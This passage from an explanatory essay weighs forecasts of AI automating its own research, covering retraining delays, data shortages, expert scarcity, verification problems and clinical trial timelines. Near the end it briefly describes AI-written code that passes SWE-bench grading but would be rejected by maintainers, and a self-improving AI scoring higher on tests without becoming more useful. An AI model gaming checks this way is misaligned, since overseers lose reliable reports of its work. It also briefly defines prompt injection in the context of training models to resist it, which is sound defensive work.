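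This assumes that halving the computation also halves the time. Limits on batch size and delays between chips set a minimum time for a training run, but current runs take far longer than that.

Davidson also built two spreadsheet models of the explosion. Both begin just after a company has used a training run of 100 days and 10^29 FLOP to produce an AI that can do all AI research. In one, the company applies every improvement immediately and spends all of its computation on finding more. In the other, it spends half on research and half on continuing to train the model.

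The second version starts slowly because the old training makes up most of the total. After 60 days, better methods make each new FLOP worth four of the original ones. But the company has used only half its computation for training in that time, which equals 30 days' worth of all its computation, compared with 100 days' worth before. Total effective training has therefore grown by a factor of only 1.6. The factor reaches 2.5 after 100 days and 13 after 200, and each gain speeds up the research that produces the next.

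In both models, progress eventually becomes infinitely fast. That can't happen in reality, but the date is a convenient marker for the end of the explosion. The table gives the number of months until that date under three assumptions about how quickly progress would accelerate without retraining.

| Doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run of 30 days | First run of 100 days |
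|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 | 4.6 |

Retraining makes the explosion a little more than three times as long if the first training run takes 100 days, and about twice as long if it takes 30 days.

Those delays are much larger than the 20 percent from the first calculation because the spreadsheets assume that software is already improving about ten times as fast as it was in early 2025, while training runs still take as long as they did then. The first calculation assumes that developers have been shortening their runs all along. By the time software progress was ten times as fast, they would have cut a 100-day run to about ten days, and retraining would no longer slow them down much. The larger delays therefore apply if full automation comes as a surprise, and the 20 percent figure applies if it comes gradually.

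The gradual version fits the situation in 2026 better, since METR and OpenAI both describe AI taking over research bit by bit. But it requires developers to shorten their training runs, which have so far been getting longer.

Better tools, better instructions and more efficient ways of running AI systems take effect immediately, without retraining, and fine-tuning takes much less time than a full training run. Davidson left these improvements out of the retraining model, and says they could allow a very fast intelligence explosion even if full runs still took a long time.

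His spreadsheets start at about the point when general AI is built, and they show how much long training runs would slow progress after that. Before then, long runs add their own length to each research cycle, but they don't interrupt a fully automatic loop, because people still do part of the research.

### Forecasts

Dwarkesh Patel, who asked in April why training on long tasks was not slowing progress, expects AI to take over research soon. In an essay on November 13, 2026, he said that AI as good as the best human AI researchers is a couple of years away, "and possibly only a couple of months" (quoted in Buntz, *As AI bubble talk grows, Dwarkesh Patel predicts recursive self-improvement*). He expects AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030 (The Long Game, *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI’s Next Leap*).

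Ege Erdil, who estimated how fast chips can run a language model, has argued, including in a 2025 interview with Patel, that general AI will take much longer to build.

Jaffe and Sherburn show how sensitive forecast dates for superintelligence are to the speed of research. When they put their three-month doubling time into an existing model, its median date moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that judgement improves as fast in real research as it does on their eight problems.

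Patel and Erdil could both accept METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has doubled in speed. If that pace held, the four years to the end of 2030 would produce roughly eight years' worth of progress at the old rate. Whether that is enough to build general AI depends on how much more progress is needed, and on whether the pace keeps rising once AI has to supply the ideas as well as the code.

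## Collecting data about work that nobody has recorded

An AI company that automated its own research would still have little data on how to do most other jobs. Its researchers work on the company's own computers, so it can easily study and record what they do. Nobody keeps a comparable record of how a plumber finds a leak or how a factory gets a new machine running. In a September 2026 paper for Forethought, Tom Davidson, who had also estimated the delay from retraining, concluded that missing data would slow an intelligence explosion but not prevent it.

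### Quantity, quality and coverage

Davidson distinguishes shortages of quantity, quality and coverage. Suppose a developer wants an AI to build the spreadsheets that investors use to value companies, and has 10,000 finished ones by junior analysts. If the AI would do better with 100,000 similar spreadsheets, the developer is short of quantity. If the analysts make mistakes that an expert would avoid, the developer is short of quality. If the files contain only finished work and none of the steps that led to it, the developer is short of coverage, and buying more files like these won't help.

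Developers already pay people to produce data about work that nobody has recorded. Forethought cites reports that OpenAI hired more than 100 former investment bankers, at about $150 an hour, to build financial models for use in training its AI.

| Shortage | Example | What faster chips can do |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | More programming exercises of the same difficulty | Generate and check exercises faster |
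| Quality | Expert solutions to hard mathematics problems | Give a model more time to think, and keep the answers that pass a check |
| Coverage | How to operate the machines in a factory | Very little until somebody records the work |

Faster chips could also help indirectly, by speeding up the search for learning methods that need less data. Davidson's argument depends on finding one.

### Why a few months of recordings might be enough

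Today's models need far more data than people do. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026) estimates that a person takes in about 200 million tokens by adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions, at least 50,000 times as many. The estimate assumes that a person takes in 2,000 words an hour. Someone who listened to ordinary speech all day would take in about 4.5 times that, but models would still train on more than 10,000 times as much.

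Davidson assumes that AI will first automate AI research and set off a software intelligence explosion, which would fit many years of progress into about one year. He expects this progress to include a learning method at least as sample-efficient as a person's. We know such efficiency is possible because people already have it. AI researchers might achieve it by improving training itself or in-context learning, in which a model learns from its input without changing its parameters. They might also use AI to produce extra training data from a small amount of real data, or find a new approach. Davidson isn't sure that better training would be enough by itself, but he expects some combination of these approaches to work.

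Davidson argues that learning methods transfer between fields much better than trained models do, so a method developed on digital tasks may still work in a hospital or a warehouse. AlphaZero's method could learn either chess or Go, even though a network that has learned only chess can't play Go. Researchers developed the transformer, the network design behind most language models, to process text, and it later worked for images, sound and robot control. Similarly, the human ability to learn evolved among hunters, and people now use it to study string theory.

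AI companies could also test whether a method transfers to new kinds of tasks, a step that was never part of evolution. They could develop the method on mathematics and programming, then try it on the online game World of Warcraft, specialised accounting software, old government computer systems and a few physical tasks. If it failed on some of them, they could change it and try again.

These examples show that a method can work in a new field, but not that it will need little data there. The transformer needed huge collections of images to learn about them. AlphaZero's method suited Go because Go, like chess, has fixed rules and a clear winner. Human learning is the example that best supports Davidson, since people learn very different jobs from modest amounts of experience.

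If the method does transfer, AI would need about as much experience of each job as a person does. Davidson estimates that 1,000 people per job could supply 300 years of experience within four months by recording their screens and wearing head cameras.

### Checking the estimate

The arithmetic is right:

1,000 people × 4 months = 4,000 months, or about 333 years

At 40 hours a week each, a group of 1,000 people records about 690,000 hours of work in four months. Playing the recordings back without a break would take 79 years. For comparison, Generalist had collected 500,000 hours of people handling objects of every kind.

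Whether 333 years are enough depends on how efficiently the AI learns. The table shows how long 1,000 people would need to record a job that a person learns in two years.

| Experience the AI needs, compared with a person | Recordings needed | Time for 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 2 years | less than a day |
| 100 times as much | 200 years | 2.4 months |
| 10,000 times as much | 20,000 years | 20 years |
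| 1,000,000 times as much | 2 million years | 2,000 years |

Davidson's conclusion doesn't require AI to learn as efficiently as people, because four months would be enough even for an AI that needed about 170 times as much experience as a person. But AI now needs at least 50,000 times as much text as a person does, and if the same gap applied to jobs, developers would have to shrink it about 300-fold.

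Covering 1,000 different jobs would require a million people to take part, and Davidson's four-month figure is for a scenario in which the whole world works together. He expects skills specific to one position to take longer, because the AI would have to follow the one person who has them, like an apprentice.

A bigger weakness is that no recording is longer than four months. Suppose a company signs a contract with a supplier that goes bankrupt two years later. The recordings might include thousands of new contracts and a few bankruptcies, but they would never show the same contract from signing to failure, so an AI might learn to sign contracts that look good for four months, whether or not they fail later.

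Developers could sometimes join short recordings together. A chess student can learn openings from some games and endgames from others, because the board shows everything that matters about the position. Recordings of a business project are harder to join, because a customer may remember a promise that a manager made a year before the recording began. Old emails and reports can fill in some of the history, but in many factories the records are on paper or stuck inside separate machines.

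### The delays Davidson accepts

Davidson accepts that missing data could delay the initial automation of AI research. Developers have plenty of code to train on, but few records of how good researchers decide which experiment to run. If training an AI on one part of the work doesn't make it better at the others, developers may have to record researchers' screens or build practice tasks for most of the job.

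He also expects two delays during the explosion, the first when human writing loses its relevance. Models understand the transformer well because people have written millions of tutorials, discussions and programs involving it. If AI invents a replacement, no such material will exist, and a model that learns poorly from a few examples may fall behind human researchers again. AI could write the tutorials itself, but a large and varied enough collection would be expensive, and models often learn less from purely AI-written text than from a mix of AI and human writing.

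The other delay would start when AI became better than the experts it learns from. Today, developers improve data largely by getting people to show what they know. After that, AI would have to create better examples than any person could, by thinking for longer or by practising on problems whose answers it can check. Davidson thinks this is possible but harder.

He argues that progress would still accelerate, because these difficulties would lengthen every stage by about the same proportion. If one stage would have taken four months and the next one month, a 50 percent increase would make them six months and six weeks. He would be surprised if data shortages more than doubled the length of the explosion.

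The argument fails if the penalty grows from one stage to the next. Suppose three stages would have taken four months, two months and one month. If the penalties multiply these times by 1.5, 3 and 6, every stage takes six months, and progress stops accelerating. Davidson reasons that the penalty shouldn't grow, because later stages have no stock of human data to lose, but nobody has measured the penalty.

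A reader of the paper raised a different objection, that research judgement has to keep up with changing methods, which may require learning from few examples. If so, AI might need human-level sample efficiency before an intelligence explosion could begin, whereas Davidson expects the explosion to produce that efficiency.

### Companies that refuse to share

Davidson is less certain that companies would hand over their recordings. Much of a company's advantage may come from what its staff know, and its competitors could use an AI trained on that knowledge. Companies that sell AI to businesses now win customers by promising never to train on the customers' data.

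An AI company could offer to pay a data owner, perhaps in shares, more than the owner would ever earn from the data. It could also offer to train a separate AI for each customer and use it nowhere else. Davidson finds the second offer more convincing, although each AI would learn more slowly from one company's data than from pooled data.

Companies might not agree to share their data even if all of them would gain from it. Davidson imagines three companies in the sandwich business, which sell bread, butter and cheese and earn $1 a year each. If all three sell their data, the industry's profit rises from $3 to $9. If only two sell, it rises to $5, but the third company takes $4 of that because it controls what the AI still lacks. The two sellers then have $1 between them instead of $2, so no pair wants to sell first. Even if all three agreed to split the $9 equally, each could earn $4 instead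 of $3 by pulling out.

Employees may resist recording the work that would replace them, and rules on customer data could cause delays in heavily regulated industries. Davidson thinks companies could deal with most legal problems by training the AI on their own systems and removing private details. In competitive industries, he expects the remaining companies to follow once a rival has adopted AI. Overall, he guesses that AI would learn to do most work in those industries within a year of the explosion. Chip speed is not the main constraint at any point in that year.

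### Knowledge in people's heads

Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI policy organisation GovAI, expects data collection to take years. He told the news site Transformer that the shortage of data starts within AI research (*A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, July 2026). Researchers have to design experiments, coordinate dozens of projects, run computing clusters the size of small cities and obtain chips that others know how to make. Much of the knowledge needed for this work is unwritten, and some depends on studies that nobody has done yet.

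Reed imagines every employee of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, wearing a camera, describing each action aloud and helping the AI when it has trouble. He thinks developers would need months of recordings before they could start training. He expects the first round to fail, after which they would have to learn how to use this new kind of data. In his view, many small delays like these would make an AI takeoff several years longer.

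The time needed to repeat a failed round depends on why it failed. If the training method was wrong, developers can try another on the same recordings, and faster chips shorten the wait. If the cameras missed something, such as a vibration that technicians feel through the floor, people have to record the work again. Five rounds, each with four months of recording and two months of analysis, would take two and a half years, while Davidson's estimate allows for one round. A first attempt can succeed, since recordings of people have already helped robots learn to handle objects, but tasks such as folding boxes are much simpler than running a chip factory.

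In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that better sample efficiency can't help where there is no relevant data. He asks how well AI would program if the internet had never existed, and guesses that people would have had to spend tens of billions of hours producing training data. He says developers now face the same lack of data for most jobs. The internet contains plenty of advice about negotiating, but hardly any complete records of negotiations. Training on that advice is like training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Programming is an exception because the text programmers leave behind is the work itself.

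Reed is right that a description often leaves out what a beginner needs. But his figure of zero counts only data that exists today, and Davidson proposes to make more. Reed writes that an AI company could build factories and pay the workers to wear cameras, but its progress would then depend on how fast it could build up a business in the real economy. The work might also change as AI took over parts of it, making some recordings out of date. Davidson and Reed both expect developers to need data from outside the data centre, and mainly disagree about whether collecting it would take months or years.

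### Scarce experts

Some data requires people who are hard to find. Trajectory Labs builds practice environments for leading AI companies. One of its projects trains models to resist prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in a web page or email to trick an AI into following them. To create realistic attacks, the company needs skilled red teamers, people who test a system by trying to break it. Peter McIntyre, who runs the company, told Transformer that there are "only so many top red teamers in the world that you can hire."

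Reed describes a similar limit at another company, Mechanize, where one engineer spends about a week building an environment that targets a single weakness in a model. At that rate, 50 engineers would take nearly four years to build 10,000 environments. A team of 1,000 could finish in ten weeks, but money can solve the problem only if that many people are able to do the work. McIntyre warns that developers who rush will "just produce slop", and says recordings of experts at work are probably too unstructured for current training methods.

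AI companies now spend billions of dollars a year on outside data and tens of billions on computing, so they could spend much more on data if it became the main limit. Davidson told Transformer that "the market economy will find a way." More money can attract people from other work and pay to train new experts, though the training takes time. McIntyre's evidence is strong for today's methods, but it applies less to an AI that learns from ordinary recordings as a person would.

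Dwarkesh Patel, whom Transformer lists among the sceptics, thought models would need "mind-stretching amounts of human expert trajectories", or step-by-step records of experts doing tasks, in every field. He was describing current reinforcement learning, which can reinforce a good solution only if the model sometimes finds one. Without examples from experts, the model has almost no chance of doing so. Patel estimated that each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, who write examples and scoring guides and explain their reasoning. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) has since brought his forecast of expert-level AI forward to 2030 at the latest.

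In November, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) described a study by Patel and Jerry Han, a Princeton student. They compared public datasets and network designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in training on recorded text than better designs did. The data had improved mainly because researchers filtered it better and generated more of it by computer. AI researchers can do both without being experts in medicine or law, so AI that automated their jobs could presumably do both too. But filtering works on text that has already been written, so it can't produce a missing record of work in a chip factory.

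### Work that is hard to check

Even with good recordings, scoring what the AI does on its own remains a problem. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (AI as Normal Technology, November 2026), the researchers Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. A verifiable task has a result that is easy to check, such as a proof or a program that must pass tests. People have to judge the result of an open-ended task, such as choosing a research question and writing a worthwhile paper about it, and they may disagree.

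Kapoor and his colleagues had leading AI agents do open-ended AI research and asked experts to review the resulting papers, which the experts clearly rejected. This is a first result, and the researchers plan to repeat the test with newer models. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but say that forecasts of explosive progress rely too heavily on verifiable tasks. They consider it an open question whether progress in fields with plentiful data carries over to fields without it, and think researchers should study this.

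Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is more optimistic. He thinks models trained on verifiable tasks also improve at other tasks, according to thezvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*. The blogger adds that many large jobs include parts a computer can check. For example, a computer can test much of a software company's code, even though nobody can automatically verify how well the whole company is run.

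A task can also be hard for a model to practise even when a computer can check the result. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026) uses this to explain why AI had learned to use websites more slowly than to write programs. A computer can easily tell whether an agent has ordered the right product, but a thousand agents can't practise the same purchase on Amazon, because the company would detect and block them. Developers have to build copies of popular websites and applications instead, which takes a lot of work. For a programming task, they can give each agent a copy of the files.

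Automatic checks can also reward the wrong thing. Reed notes that project maintainers would reject almost half of the AI-written changes that pass automatic grading on SWE-bench, a well-known programming test. An isolated AI that improved itself against such tests might score higher every week without becoming much more useful.

When a commenter raised a similar objection, Patel proposed measures of general ability that are harder to game, such as how quickly an AI masters a video game it has never seen, or whether an AI trained only on texts from before 1700 could work out general relativity. These would test learning and reasoning well, and a company could run the video game test thousands of times a day. Neither would show whether an AI could run a hospital ward, but a method that did well on many unfamiliar tasks would be more promising than one that did well only on programming.

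### Facts that take years to exist

Some data is missing because the events haven't happened yet. Reed argues that a simulator can't predict how customers will react to a new product, because their preferences become known only when they choose whether to buy it. He compares this with the board game Twilight Imperium. He spends weeks planning for each game, and the other players make his plans useless within about five minutes.

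Medicine has much longer waits. In his interview with Patel, Amodei speculated that clinical trials might take about a year once AI designed better drugs. Asimov Press' *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* replies that a trial's chance of success and its length are separate. About 90 percent of drugs that enter trials fail. If AI cut that to 10 percent, companies would run far fewer failed trials, but they would still have to recruit patients, treat them and wait for the results.

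Researchers can first test drugs for osteoporosis, a disease that weakens bones, on rats without ovaries, which lose bone much as women do after menopause. Partly for that reason, 83.7 percent of large final-stage osteoporosis trials succeed, compared with an average of about 57.8 percent across all diseases. Yet these trials usually have to follow 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years, because fractures are uncommon and researchers need enough of them to tell whether the drug works. Each trial costs $500 million to $1 billion.

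A standard formula gives the number of fractures needed for an 80 percent chance of detecting the drug's effect:

fractures needed ≈ 31 / (ln r)²

Here r is the fracture rate with the new drug divided by the rate with the old treatment. Suppose 12,000 people take part, half in each group, and 1 percent of those on the old treatment break a bone each year. If the new drug prevents 30 percent of those fractures, r is 0.7 and the trial needs about 247 fractures, which takes 2.4 years. If it prevents half of them, r is 0.5 and the trial needs 65 fractures, which takes about nine months.

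So Asimov Press is right that a drug's trial doesn't get shorter just because the drug is more likely to work, though it might if the drug works much better. A nine-month trial would still miss side effects that first appear in the fourth year, even with 100,000 participants.

Researchers sometimes use an earlier sign of benefit, called a surrogate endpoint, such as a change in bone density instead of a fracture. Regulators accepted such measures in about 92 percent of approvals for blood cancers, but only about half of those for solid tumours. A 2015 study found that blood cancers attracted 112 percent more private research investment, and attributed the difference to shorter trials. But researchers must first show that the early sign predicts the outcome that matters, which can take a long trial.

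Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan accept that trials limit how quickly AI can improve medicine, but want researchers to ask how to speed them up. They suggest examining whether computer simulations could replace some tests and how regulators might change their procedures. AI might also help recruit patients and handle paperwork. These changes could remove months of delay around the treatment, but researchers would still have to wait for a patient's bones to age.

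Confirming a correct scientific theory can also take decades or longer, as Patel points out in *Terence Tao*, a March 2026 interview with the mathematician. When Copernicus put the sun at the centre of the solar system, his circular orbits predicted the planets' positions less accurately than the old theory did. More than 60 years later, Johannes Kepler published elliptical orbits that fit better, which he had worked out from decades of observations by Tycho Brahe. Mars takes nearly two years to go round the sun, so watching ten orbits takes about 19 years.

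### Knowing and finding out

Waits like these need not delay general AI, because people don't know the missing facts either. No doctor knows the five-year results of a trial that began last month. A general AI would have to design such a trial, interpret the early results and treat patients in the meantime, as doctors do. It could do all that years before the trial ended.

Technicians use knowledge at work that nobody has written down, but an AI may not need it in advance. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, recalls a dinner at which a biologist described looking at slides to decide whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that developers could easily train a model to do that. Patel thought this missed the point, because laboratories prepare slides differently and it would not be worthwhile to build a training system for every small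 task in every laboratory. People are useful because they can learn such tasks from a colleague's explanation and a little practice.

By that standard, developers need an AI that can learn a new job about as quickly as a new employee, so they don't have to record every job before they have general AI. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's stricter standard also allows for training, as long as it is quick and affordable. Recordings would still affect how soon AI could do each job well, but much of that learning could happen after general AI existed.

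Developers would still have to find such a learning method and test it. Reed doubts that they could tell a good method from a bad one without a wide range of real problems to test them on. How much this testing slows them down depends on how soon the better method shows its advantage. Ten comparisons in a row would take five years if the advantage appears only after six months on the job, but two working weeks if it appears within an afternoon on unfamiliar software.
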